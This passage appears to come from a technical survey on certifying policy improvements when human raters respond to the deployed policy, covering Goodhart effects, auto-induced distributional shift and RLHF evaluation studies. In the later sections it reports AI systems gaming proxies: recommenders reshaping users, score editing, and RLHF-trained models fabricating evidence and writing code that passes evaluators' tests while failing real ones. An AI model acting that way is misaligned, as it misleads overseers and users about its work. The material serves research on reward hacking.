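No statistical method can, in general, detect this danger from the log. Two possible worlds show why. In the fixed world, raters give A an average of 0.45 and B an average of 0.55 under every policy. In the responsive world, their ratings follow the formulas above. The all-B policy gains 0.025 in the fixed world and loses 0.025 in the responsive one, so a good procedure would approve it in the first and reject it in the second.

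1. The baseline produced the whole log. Style A had a 25% share from the first record to the last.
2. At that share, raters in the two worlds behave identically. They give each possible rating to each style with the same probability, so any particular log is equally likely in either world.
3. A procedure computes its answer from the log, the two policies and perhaps some random draws of its own. These are the same in both worlds, so the procedure approves the all-B policy with the same probability in both.
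4. A valid procedure approves a policy that is worse than the baseline with probability at most δ. The all-B policy is worse in the responsive world, so the procedure approves it there with probability at most δ.

By the third premise, the procedure also approves the all-B policy with probability at most δ in the fixed world, where the improvement is real. At δ = 0.05, any procedure that is valid in both worlds rejects the all-B policy there at least 95% of the time, however long the log is.

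The same reasoning applies to a procedure that reports a lower bound on the candidate's average rating after deployment. The true average is 0.55 in the fixed world and 0.50 in the responsive one. To be valid in the responsive world, the bound must be 0.50 or less with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound has the same distribution in both worlds, so it must also be 0.50 or less with at least that probability in the fixed world, even though the true average there is 0.55.

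In a third world, the baseline data are again the same, but raters give 0 to every answer if the assistant departs from the baseline at all. A bound that is valid in this world must be no higher than 0 with probability at least 1 − δ, and the company knew before collecting any data that an average rating could not be below 0. Unless the company assumes some limit on how raters may respond, a certificate therefore cannot guarantee more than the lowest possible score for any policy except the baseline, which raters have already responded to.

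It is very likely that no group of people would react as strongly to a small change in style as the third world assumes, but the log provides no evidence for this. If the company rules that world out for this reason, it is relying on what it knows about people, and the guarantee depends on that knowledge as well as on the data. A Bayesian analysis gives the same answer. If the company thinks before looking at the log that the fixed world is four times as likely as the responsive one, it should think the same afterwards, because the log is equally probable in both.

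The second premise requires only that one responsive world be indistinguishable from the fixed world in the log. Other responsive worlds might be detectable. The baseline picks styles at random, so a rater who reads ten answers has about a 6% chance of seeing only B, and if people tire of B within a short run, the company might notice a dip in those ratings. But raters who respond to the assistant's general mixture of styles, perhaps because they have formed an opinion of the product, would rate a chance run of B answers just as they rate any others.

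Missing coverage is easier to fix. If a style never appears in the log, the baseline can use it on a few questions to collect ratings. But a baseline that keeps its own mixture of styles can't produce ratings from a period with a different mixture. The first premise would be false if the log covered several earlier policies with different shares of A.

### Putting a limit on the response

The argument leaves open a repair by assumption. If the company can rule out the worlds with large responses, it can subtract the largest remaining response from the certified gain:

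realised gain ≥ certified gain − largest possible response.

Researchers usually set the limit by assuming bounded *sensitivity*, a cap on how much rewards or transitions can change per unit of change in the policy. Mandal and colleagues make this assumption, and Mandal and Radanović call it standard in this literature. These researchers mostly use it to prove that repeated retraining converges, but it also bounds the response term for a single deployment.

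For sequences of decisions, the calculation needs the simulation lemma, which bounds how much one policy's return can differ between two similar decision processes. Researchers normally apply it to a real environment and an imperfect model of it, but it also applies to the same candidate policy in M(b) and M(π).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma for rewards between 0 and 1. Let e_R be the largest difference, in any state, between the candidate's expected rewards in the two processes. Let e_T be the largest difference between its next-state probabilities, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. Then

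|V(π | π) − V(π | b)| ≤ e_R / (1 − γ) + γ · e_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

The first term sums a reward error that recurs at every step, using 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The second is larger because a changed transition can affect everything that follows. A total difference of e_T moves at most e_T/2 of the probability to worse states, where later rewards can be lower by up to 1/(1 − γ). The change recurs at every step, which gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ). If rewards have sensitivity L_R, transitions have sensitivity L_T, and the policies are a distance D apart, the company can use e_R = L_R · D and e_T = L_T · D.

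Changes in rewards and transitions can alter the return much more when the discount factor is higher. At γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10. A change of 0.01 in rewards can alter the return by up to 0.1, and a change of 0.01 in transitions can alter it by up to 0.45. At γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, and the same changes can alter the return by up to 1 and 49.5, respectively.

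The simple formula becomes useless if transitions change much more than this. With γ = 0.99 and a transition change of 0.03, it allows a response of 148.5, which is more than the highest possible return. Lobel and Parr therefore derive a sharper version:

|V(π | π) − V(π | b)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e_R) / (1 − γ(1 − e_T/2)).

It gives about 60 in that case and about 33 for a transition change of 0.01. No better bound is possible in general, because they construct a pair of two-state processes that reaches it exactly. For the assistant, one state could be a user who is still talking and rates every answer 1, and the other a user who has left and gives nothing. Suppose users never left under the baseline and have a 0.5% chance of leaving after each answer under the candidate. With γ = 0.99, the return falls from 100 to about 67, even though the change would be hard to notice in any single conversation.

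Constants can't be compared directly between papers that use different conventions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) states the lemma with total variation distance, which is half of Lobel and Parr's sum of absolute differences. Basu and colleagues allow rewards between −Rmax and Rmax, so the range of rewards is 2Rmax instead of 1.

The sensitivity also depends on how one measures a change. When the assistant moves a share x from A to B, the probability of each style changes by x and its average rating changes by 0.2x. Dividing the largest change in ratings by the largest change in probabilities gives a sensitivity of 0.2. Mandal and colleagues use the square root of the sum of squared changes for both ratings and probabilities, which also gives 0.2. Basu and colleagues add up the absolute changes in rewards and divide by the largest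 change in probabilities, which gives 0.4 for the same raters.

### Applying the limit to the assistant

Suppose the company knows that no style's average rating can move by more than 0.2 per unit of share moved. The all-B policy moves a share of 0.25, so the response could lower its average rating by as much as 0.05. Subtracting this from the certified gain of 0.025 leaves −0.025, and the company correctly keeps the baseline. The bound is exact here because the candidate uses only B and the rating for B falls by the full 0.05.

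Smaller steps also fail. Moving a share x towards B has a certified gain of 0.1x, but the sensitivity allows a loss of 0.2x, so the guaranteed gain is −0.1x. Both amounts are proportional to x, so whether a step passes depends on their ratio and not on the size of the step. If the sensitivity were 0.06 instead of 0.2, every step towards B would pass, and the all-B policy would have a guaranteed gain of 0.01.

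The sensitivity bound is usually pessimistic because it ignores the direction of the response. At a 20% share of A, it allows a realised loss of up to 0.005, while the actual loss is 0.001. The rating for A rises as the rating for B falls, and the bound does not account for this. A company that knew the complete formulas for the raters' responses could calculate the realised gain exactly, but the bound requires only a single number.

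Sampling error makes the requirement stricter. With 20,000 ratings, subtracting the baseline's upper bound from the candidate's lower bound gives a certified gain of at least about 0.005 with 90% confidence. The all-B policy passes only if the response allowance is smaller than that, which requires a sensitivity below about 0.019 per unit of share. With unlimited data, the sensitivity could be as high as 0.1. A longer log therefore helps once the company has a limit on the response, because it leaves more certified gain to set against that limit, but the company can't learn the limit from the log.

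The limit must also hold for the policies the company might actually deploy, since a response that is small on average gives little protection. Wang and colleagues prove a similar point about evaluation errors. If 100 policies have true values evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and an evaluation swaps the values of two neighbours but gets the other 98 right, its average error is about 0.0002. But if the improvement process always proposes replacing the better of those two policies with the worse one, the evaluation approves a harmful change every time.

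They also give a condition that excludes such cases. If the evaluation is within ε of the deployed value for every policy, the estimated improvement is within 2ε of the real one, because the estimates for the current policy and its replacement can each be off by ε. The estimated improvement therefore has the correct sign whenever the real improvement is larger than 2ε in absolute value. In safe policy improvement, the log comes from the baseline's own process, so the baseline's estimated value is correct apart from sampling error, and only the candidate's error of up to ε remains.

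### Small steps and sudden responses

Keeping a policy close to the baseline limits how much raters change their ratings only if raters react gradually to changes in the policy. Operators often treat closeness as a safeguard in its own right, as developers do when they penalize distance from the baseline in training from human feedback. Closeness does keep importance weights near 1 and the assistant's replies similar to those people have already rated.

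Suppose instead that the raters read carefully as long as at least a quarter of the answers are in style A. Below that share, they get bored and skim, and every rating drops by 0.30. Under the baseline, exactly 25% of the answers are in style A, so the raters still read carefully and the log looks the same as before.

A candidate that uses A for 24% of answers has importance weights of 0.96 for A and about 1.01 for B, and an effective sample size of 19,989 out of 20,000. Its certified gain is 0.001, but after deployment the average falls from 0.525 to 0.226. A candidate that uses A for 24.9% of answers is ten times closer to the baseline, but the average still falls by almost exactly 0.30. Any drop below 25%, however small, causes the loss, so the raters' sensitivity to the policy has no finite bound.

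Jumps like this can arise when people choose between distinct options. A rater who finds careful reading and skimming almost equally attractive may switch because of a very small change, and so may a user choosing between two competing assistants. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) notes that sensitivity assumptions are hard to verify and can fail when several agents each choose their best response to the others, because the best response may change abruptly.

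Experiments in this field have done little to test whether the assumption is realistic. Mandal and colleagues evaluated their methods in a two-agent gridworld and gave the second agent a smooth response function, so its response was gradual by design. Basu and colleagues describe this gridworld as the only benchmark currently available for performative reinforcement learning.

Mandal replaces sensitivity with a weaker condition on transitions, which he calls bounded transition range. It limits how much the transition rules of any two policies can differ, but it doesn't require similar policies to have similar rules. He uses it to study whether learning stabilizes over many deployments. A similar limit on the range of ratings would also work for a single certificate, since it would allow sudden jumps but limit their size.

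This kind of limit favours different candidates because small steps have smaller certified gains but the same possible loss. If no style's average rating can differ by more than 0.02 between any two policies, the all-B policy has a guaranteed gain of 0.025 − 0.02 = 0.005 and passes, ignoring sampling error. A candidate that keeps A at 10% fails because its certified gain is only 0.015. For the raters who start to skim, the range is 0.30, far larger than the all-B policy's certified gain of 0.025, which is the largest available, so no candidate passes.

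## Causal Goodhart, auto-induced shift and other ways a measure can change

The response term measures how much a candidate's score changes, but doesn't identify the cause. A loss of 0.05 could come from bored raters, a different set of users or a fault in the software that stores the ratings. Two lines of research name these causes. One starts from Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and the other from *distributional shift*, a change over time in the data that a machine-learning system receives.

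### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. For the company, the goal is the intended outcome and the proxy is the rating. The paper distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect.

*Regressional Goodhart* occurs because an imperfect proxy is partly noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise that happened to raise them. If answer quality and rating noise are normally distributed with the same variance, an answer rated two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests Bayesian reasoning as the natural correction.

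*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its relation to the goal is different. Wind speed, for instance, depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. Similarly, raters might prefer longer answers up to a page but dislike anything longer. If the log contains no answers longer than a page, a coverage check will reveal the gap.

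*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone acts on a system to raise the proxy and the action breaks the causal relation that made the proxy track the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Many windmills in one area can change the wind enough to invalidate the model, even if the planner understood the original relationship perfectly.

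The same example shows the difference between extremal and causal Goodhart. The wind above the boundary layer follows its own rule whether or not anyone builds there, so measurements at that height would have revealed that rule. Measurements taken before construction could not have recorded the wind behind the windmills, although a physical model might have predicted it. Similarly, the company's log contains no ratings from people who had seen only style B.

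*Adversarial Goodhart* involves another agent with its own goals. The agent may cause the failure through any of the other three mechanisms, so the categories overlap. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad, and that it depends on agents while the others have statistical definitions. Raters who tire of style B are not gaming the measure, but if they were paid per answer and began giving everything full marks to finish sooner, the failure would be a case of adversarial Goodhart that works through the causal mechanism.

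### Where the intervention falls

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart by the point at which someone intervenes.

An *intermediary intervention* acts on a link between the goal and the measure. Suppose the assistant sounds confident when its answer is correct and hedges when it is unsure, and raters reward confidence. Ratings then track correctness through tone. A new policy that makes every answer sound confident breaks that link and raises the ratings, even if the answers are no more correct than before.

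A *shared-cause intervention* acts on something that affects both the goal and the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine students who take two tests with correlated scores. A teacher who trains general test-taking skills may raise both scores, but the remaining differences between students then come more from other factors, so one score predicts the other less well. The overall result may still be an improvement, but further selection on the measure achieves less.

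*Metric manipulation* sets the measure directly, as when a teacher changes grades without affecting what anyone has learned. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies a learning problem that it classifies as metric manipulation. The learner's earlier actions affect a variable that also changes by chance, so the learner has to separate its own effects from those of other mechanisms.

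None of these diagrams exactly fits the tired raters. The closest match is Manheim and Garrabrant's analysis of the cobra story, where an agent changes another cause of the measure, one that was constant in the original data. The raters' patience is such a cause, constant in the log because a quarter of the answers were always in style A, and deploying the all-B policy changes it. Unlike in the cobra story, nobody intends the change, and it lowers the measure.

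Causal Goodhart therefore overlaps with a changed reward-generating process, but either can occur without the other. When a policy makes every answer sound confident, the raters may still give any particular text the same rating as before. In that case, the reward terms in the importance weight still cancel and the certificate is correct about the ratings, even though the ratings no longer track correctness. A company that cares only about ratings has no gap between goal and proxy, so by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition it can't have a Goodhart effect, but its all-B policy still loses 0.025.

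Some work on language models uses "causal Goodhart" differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats it as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. Its example is a reward model that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Training against that model produces longer answers that are no better. The reward model stays the same throughout, so this usage does not imply that the source of the reward has responded to the policy.

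### One changed action or a whole changed policy

Importance weighting corrects very well for *confounding*, in which something outside the comparison influences both the choice of action and the result. This doesn't mean that it corrects for other causal problems.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates confounding with a study of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 cases (78%), and a less invasive procedure succeeded in 289 of 350 (83%). But doctors had used the less invasive procedure mostly on small stones, which are easier to treat. Surgery had a higher success rate on both small stones (93% vs. 87%) and large ones (73% vs. 69%).

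Reweighting by stone size corrects the comparison. Small stones made up 357 of the 700 cases, or 51%. The expected success rate would be 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73%, or about 83%, if every patient had surgery, and 0.51 × 87% + 0.49 × 69%, or about 78%, if every patient had the other procedure, which reverses the order of the unadjusted overall rates. This calculation assumes that stone size was the only confounder, which nobody can be sure of when doctors choose the treatment. Choosing the treatment at random with recorded probabilities removes this doubt, because nothing else can influence the choice.

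Bottou and colleagues found a similar reversal in 4,000 pages from Bing. Users clicked the second advertisement 7.5% of the time when the one above it had a high predicted click rate, and 6.2% of the time otherwise. When the researchers split the pages by the second advertisement's own predicted click rate, the difference reversed in both groups. The likely confounder was the user's intention, since people who are shopping click more on everything.

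The assistant's baseline chooses styles at random with known probabilities, so its log doesn't have this problem. Even if it had used style B mainly for easy questions, the weights would correct for that, provided the log recorded the question and the probability of each style. The weighted log gives a sound estimate of what would have happened if a particular question had received a B answer instead of an A answer, with everything else unchanged.

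A policy that applies to everyone can have a different result. Suppose the hospital gave surgery to all 700 patients. Its surgeons would perform twice as many operations, and if they became overworked, the success rate might drop well below 83%. Randomising treatment would not have prevented the error of expecting 83%, because that rate applies when surgeons operate on half the patients.

Bottou and colleagues restrict their question to how an advertising system would have performed with a different model "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". This relies on what they call an *isolation assumption*, that the outcome of one trial does not affect the others. They say this is true only up to a point and needs constant scrutiny. The advertisements on one page affect a user's satisfaction a little, and the accumulated effect becomes measurable after a few weeks. Users who see too many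 irrelevant advertisements can learn to ignore them all.

In their main experiment, Bottou and colleagues varied the reserve, the minimum score an advertisement on Bing needed to appear above the search results. They multiplied the reserves by a random number on each page, with 95% of the multipliers between 0.52 and 1.74, and collected data from 22 million pages over five weeks. They then reweighted these data to estimate what would happen at other reserve levels. When they lowered the reserves by about 18% on a separate group of pages, the measured numbers of clicks and advertisements closely matched the estimates.

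However, to match the isolation assumption, they assigned each page to a group without regard to who was viewing it, so a regular user would have seen pages from several groups. No set of users consistently saw pages with the lower reserves for five weeks, so the agreement does not show how users would have reacted to a permanent change.

The company could make this mistake in a live trial. Suppose it uses the all-B policy for a random tenth of answers and the baseline for the rest, and every rater sees both. The overall share of style A falls from 25% to 22.5%. By the formulas for the responsive raters, style B then averages 0.545 and style A 0.455. The all-B policy scores 0.545 in the trial and the baseline about 0.523, a gain of about 0.022, but full deployment would produce a loss of 0.025. The trial would show the loss if the company instead assigned each rater to a single policy for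 long enough, and the raters responded only to what they themselves read.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. The paper's main example is a news recommender whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. Its measured accuracy can rise because it gets better at predicting or because its users become easier to predict.

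Whether a shift is auto-induced depends on its cause. A crash-prediction system trained on summer data may fail on snowy roads because of a distributional shift, but that shift is not auto-induced, since the system did not cause the snow. A system that warns drivers of collisions does induce a shift, because drivers brake and the predicted collisions don't happen. That shift is the purpose of the system, and Krueger and colleagues stress that auto-induced shift is neither good nor bad in itself.

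Auto-induced shift can take two forms. *Covariate shift* changes P(x), the distribution of inputs. For example, a site that publishes inflammatory articles may attract users with extreme views and drive moderate users away. *Concept shift* changes P(y | x), the relation between an input and its label. For example, a user who reads a false story may come to find it more credible and then take more interest in similar stories.

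These two forms correspond to the two terms that must cancel in the importance weight. For the assistant, covariate shift changes d(s), the probability of each question, and concept shift changes R(r | s, a), the probability of each rating for a given style and question. Raters growing tired of style B is an example of auto-induced concept shift. Unlike causal Goodhart, this term applies whether or not the company has a further goal behind the rating.

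### Incentives to change the users

A learner may cause a shift as a side effect or because the shift improves its score. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. They call it *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, and *pursued* if the learner behaves that way.

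If some users are harder to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive to drive them away, because its later predictions would then be more accurate. This incentive is *hidden* from a learner that optimizes only the accuracy of its current prediction. Changing the training method may reveal it, even if the performance measure stays the same.

To study this, Krueger and colleagues built two very small tests in which the learner should ignore a delayed benefit. They combined ordinary learners with *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

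In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so predicting zero for both is best at any single step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no variance at the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes the first number's entire variance from the next step's error. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts more error now to reduce its error later.

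The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The rewards are as follows.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, but it lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should maximize only its current reward, which means defecting. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means the agent has learned to change its future circumstances.

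The ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Learners trained with population-based training often failed, especially in large populations with short intervals between selections. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusual learner that invests in its future, and frequent selection gives it more chances to spread.

Krueger and colleagues proposed two explanations and ran a control experiment for each. The first is that selection may favour behaviour that brings reward over a longer period than the individual learner considers. When they replaced population-based training with REINFORCE, another outer learning method that maximised total reward over the interval, the agents failed only if the interval was longer than one step, which fits this explanation.

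The other explanation is that a learner's current behaviour is correlated with its previous behaviour. An experiment isolated this effect using Q-learning, which keeps an average reward for each action, with no outer loop and a discount factor of 0. An agent that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for −0.5. Its averages can then hide the half-point advantage of defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. This required a particular starting point, including one artificial memory of defecting. Agents without such a start always learned to defect.

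The researchers then simulated a news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. Showing an article always increases that user type's interest in similar articles. It also changes how often that type of user returns, depending on how much they like what they see. Small neural networks, trained in populations of 20, learned to predict the clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials with and without selection for accuracy every 10 steps.

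Population-based training made predictions improve faster. It also made the user base and users' interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user. Among equally accurate learners, population-based training was associated with more shift when accuracy was above 60% and less shift when it was below.

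This simulation shows that a training method can increase a shift in a recommender's audience while the performance measure stays the same. It does not show that real recommenders change their audiences, because the researchers wrote the shift into the simulation's rules. The pattern also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users, and on the audience changing faster than individual users' interests.

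A company that repeatedly deploys several versions of its assistant and keeps the one with the best ratings has added a similar outer loop. It will tend to keep versions that happen to make raters more lenient. Selection from a baseline log differs because a candidate that has never run can't have influenced the people who produced the ratings.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call *context swapping*. It places each learner in its own copy of the environment and moves all the learners to a different copy at each step. If there are more copies than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to an environment it has changed until after the next round. A learner that gives up reward now to improve conditions later passes the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, and gains no advantage over its competitors.

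This worked in the small tests, reducing the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The Q-learning agents passed in every run.

In the recommender simulation, the method did not noticeably reduce the speed or size of the shift under population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this environment because the copies begin with identical users but diverge, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another. Another difficulty may be that every article in the simulation increases interest in its own topic, regardless of which learner chose it or who benefits, so users' interests would keep changing even if no learner had anything to gain.

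### Shifts without an incentive

The all-B policy has no incentive to tire the raters, since their fatigue lowers its score. They tire anyway.

Krueger and colleagues note that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, since the behaviour may still occur incidentally. They often prefer to remove the incentive to change people's preferences rather than reward the learner for keeping them as they are, because that reward would give the learner a reason to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good evidence.

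*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) makes the same distinction for a more formal method. It uses the term *delicate state* for parts of the world, such as users' preferences, that are easy to manipulate and hard to define a suitable reward for. The method uses a diagram of the causal paths from actions to reward to train the agent only on effects that do not pass through the delicate state. The agent therefore gains nothing in training by manipulating preferences, but it may still change them because the objective does not penalize doing so.

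Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that recommended content influences users, so choosing a recommender also means choosing which internal states to induce in them. Training for long-term results adds a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. Both kinds of influence matter equally for a safety certificate, because the size of the response term doesn't depend on whether the change was accidental or the result of an incentive.

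### What a baseline certificate accounts for

A seasonal change can invalidate the company's estimate even if ratings don't respond to the candidate policy. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) points out that conventional estimators value a policy as if it had been deployed in the past. If every rating falls by 0.05 in winter, the all-B policy will average 0.50 instead of 0.55, but the baseline would have fallen by the same amount, so the gain of 0.025 remains. If winter lowers only the ratings of style B, by 0.12, the all-B policy averages 0.43 and the baseline would have averaged 0.435, so the certificate is also wrong about how the two policies compare.

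A change in the user mix is easier to handle if the company knows about it and it does not depend on the policy. Suppose half the raters are students, who give style B 0.65, and half are professionals, who give it 0.45. Both groups give style A 0.45. If a university contract will raise the share of students to three quarters, the analyst can multiply the weight of each student's rating by 1.5 and each professional's by 0.5. The estimate becomes 0.60 for the all-B policy and about 0.563 for the baseline.

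Now suppose there is no contract, but professionals dislike reading only style B and begin to leave, until students make up three quarters of the raters. The all-B policy again averages 0.60, even though nobody likes style B more than before. That is 0.075 above the baseline's original average, or three times the certified gain. This is auto-induced covariate shift, and the analyst could not have included it in the weights because the new mix did not exist before deployment.

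The same average can also result from a change in raters' standards. If seeing many B answers convinces people that good answers should sound like B, everyone's rating for B might rise by 0.05, from 0.55 to 0.60. This is auto-induced concept shift. If the answers are no more correct or useful than before, it is also a form of causal Goodhart, because deployment has weakened the link between the rating and what it is meant to measure.

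Editing the score log could also produce 0.60, if a script began adding 0.05 to every rating when the candidate went live. This is metric manipulation, and the certificate doesn't account for it. But if editing scores is one of the assistant's own actions and the baseline sometimes took it, the log contains the inflated scores that followed. An analyst who counts editing as an action can then correctly predict that a candidate that edits more often will have higher recorded ratings. The certificate would be true of those ratings even if the policy were worthless.

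| Case | What changes after deployment | Does the candidate cause it? | Does the certificate account for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline used style B mainly for easy questions | Nothing | No | Yes, with recorded questions and probabilities |
| Season | Ratings, questions or both | No | No |
| University contract | User mix | No | Only after reweighting to the new mix |
| Professionals leave | User mix | Yes | No |
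| Raters tire or are persuaded | Rating of the same answer | Yes | No |
| Script starts adding to scores | Recorded score of the same answer | Only if the candidate runs the script | No |
| Score editing already in the log | Nothing in the scoring process | Not applicable | Yes for the recorded score, no for the intended outcome |

### Three ways certificate and outcome come apart

A certificate can fail by chance, with probability at most δ, or because of outside events such as a change of season. Even if neither happens, the company may deploy a candidate with a valid certificate and not get what it wanted. This can happen in three ways.

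1. *The measured reward does not rise.* The raters tire of style B, and their average falls to 0.50 when the certificate implied a gain over 0.525. The reversals that Wang and colleagues found in poker are of this type. They emphasise that this can happen with a fixed evaluator that nobody exploits.

2. *The measured reward rises because the rater changed.* The average reaches 0.60 after professionals leave, or after those who remain come to prefer style B. The prediction of an improvement was correct, but part of the rise reflects a change in who is rating or how they judge. The answers may be no better by the standards the raters had before, and they may be worse.

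3. *The measured reward rises with an unchanged rater, while the intended outcome worsens.* Suppose 85% of A answers are correct and only 70% of B answers are, but raters like B's confident tone. The all-B policy raises the average rating from 0.525 to 0.55, exactly as certified, and the share of correct answers falls from about 74% to 70%.

Only the first two involve a change in the reward-generating process. The third can happen with a fixed reward function, and researchers have studied it mostly in that setting. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the expected pattern, in which training on a proxy at first improves the true objective, then makes it worse once the two are no longer correlated. It reports that this happens with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards.

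The correlation between a proxy and a goal can weaken without making the outcome worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies cases by what happens to the goal as the proxy reaches high values. In the weak case, the proxy and the goal stop being correlated. In the strong case, the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum. In the benign case, the correlation also disappears, but the goal still reaches its maximum. For example, if confident answers were also the most correct ones the assistant could give, ratings might stop distinguishing between them, but relying on ratings up to that point would not have harmed the company.

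The company can detect only the first of the three failures from its average rating. To separate the other two, it could give a sample of the deployed assistant's B answers to raters who are still using the baseline. If these raters score the answers at about 0.55 while the candidate's own raters score them at 0.60, the raters have changed. If both groups score them at 0.55, there is no sign that the raters have changed, and the company has to check some other way whether the answers are correct.

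A limit on the response helps with the first two failures but not with the third, where the response term is already zero.

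## Evidence that raters and users respond to the model

Tests in which the same people compare an old and a new language model side by side have produced striking but disputed results. These tests can show that the answers changed, but not whether using a model changes the people who rate it. Finding that out takes longer and requires real users, because simulated users show boredom or changes of opinion only if they are programmed to.

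### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people that it has done it well. They distinguished the intended outcome (a correct answer), the measured reward (approval from a person with limited time) and the automatic score that stood in for that person during training.

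The experiments used two tasks. In question answering, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In programming, it wrote a Python program. The program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. Both models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

For question answering, Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model with a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' replies. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

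Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after training. A *false positive* is a wrong output that the evaluator accepts as correct.

| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
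|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise in those rates can't be due to the model failing different questions.

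With the task-specific reward, the evaluators also seem to have rejected more correct answers. Their error rate rose by 15.6 points, but approval rose by only 6.0. If correctness stayed the same, about 10.8 points of the extra errors came from accepting wrong answers and 4.8 from rejecting right ones, so the trained model's arguments were harder to judge for both right and wrong answers.

In these results, unchanged raters gave higher scores to answers that were no better. The same pool of raters judged both versions of the model without knowing which was which, and nobody judged the same question twice. They did not put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes for answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

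After training, the question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Programs written after training were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but it was clearly laid out and the evaluator could easily find the mistake.

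As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models with an "oracle reward" for correctness. The question-answering model earned it only for a correct answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had under the imitation rewards. Evaluators often chose "unsure" with the question-answering model, because its training had not rewarded convincing explanations.

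This control suggests that the imperfect reward caused the misleading outputs and that the training code could improve correctness when the reward was right. It does not show that the imperfect reward was realistic.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit, and may explain a significant portion of the findings. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a longer version of the critique, they call their own empirical evidence partial but argue that the bugs alone threaten the conclusions.

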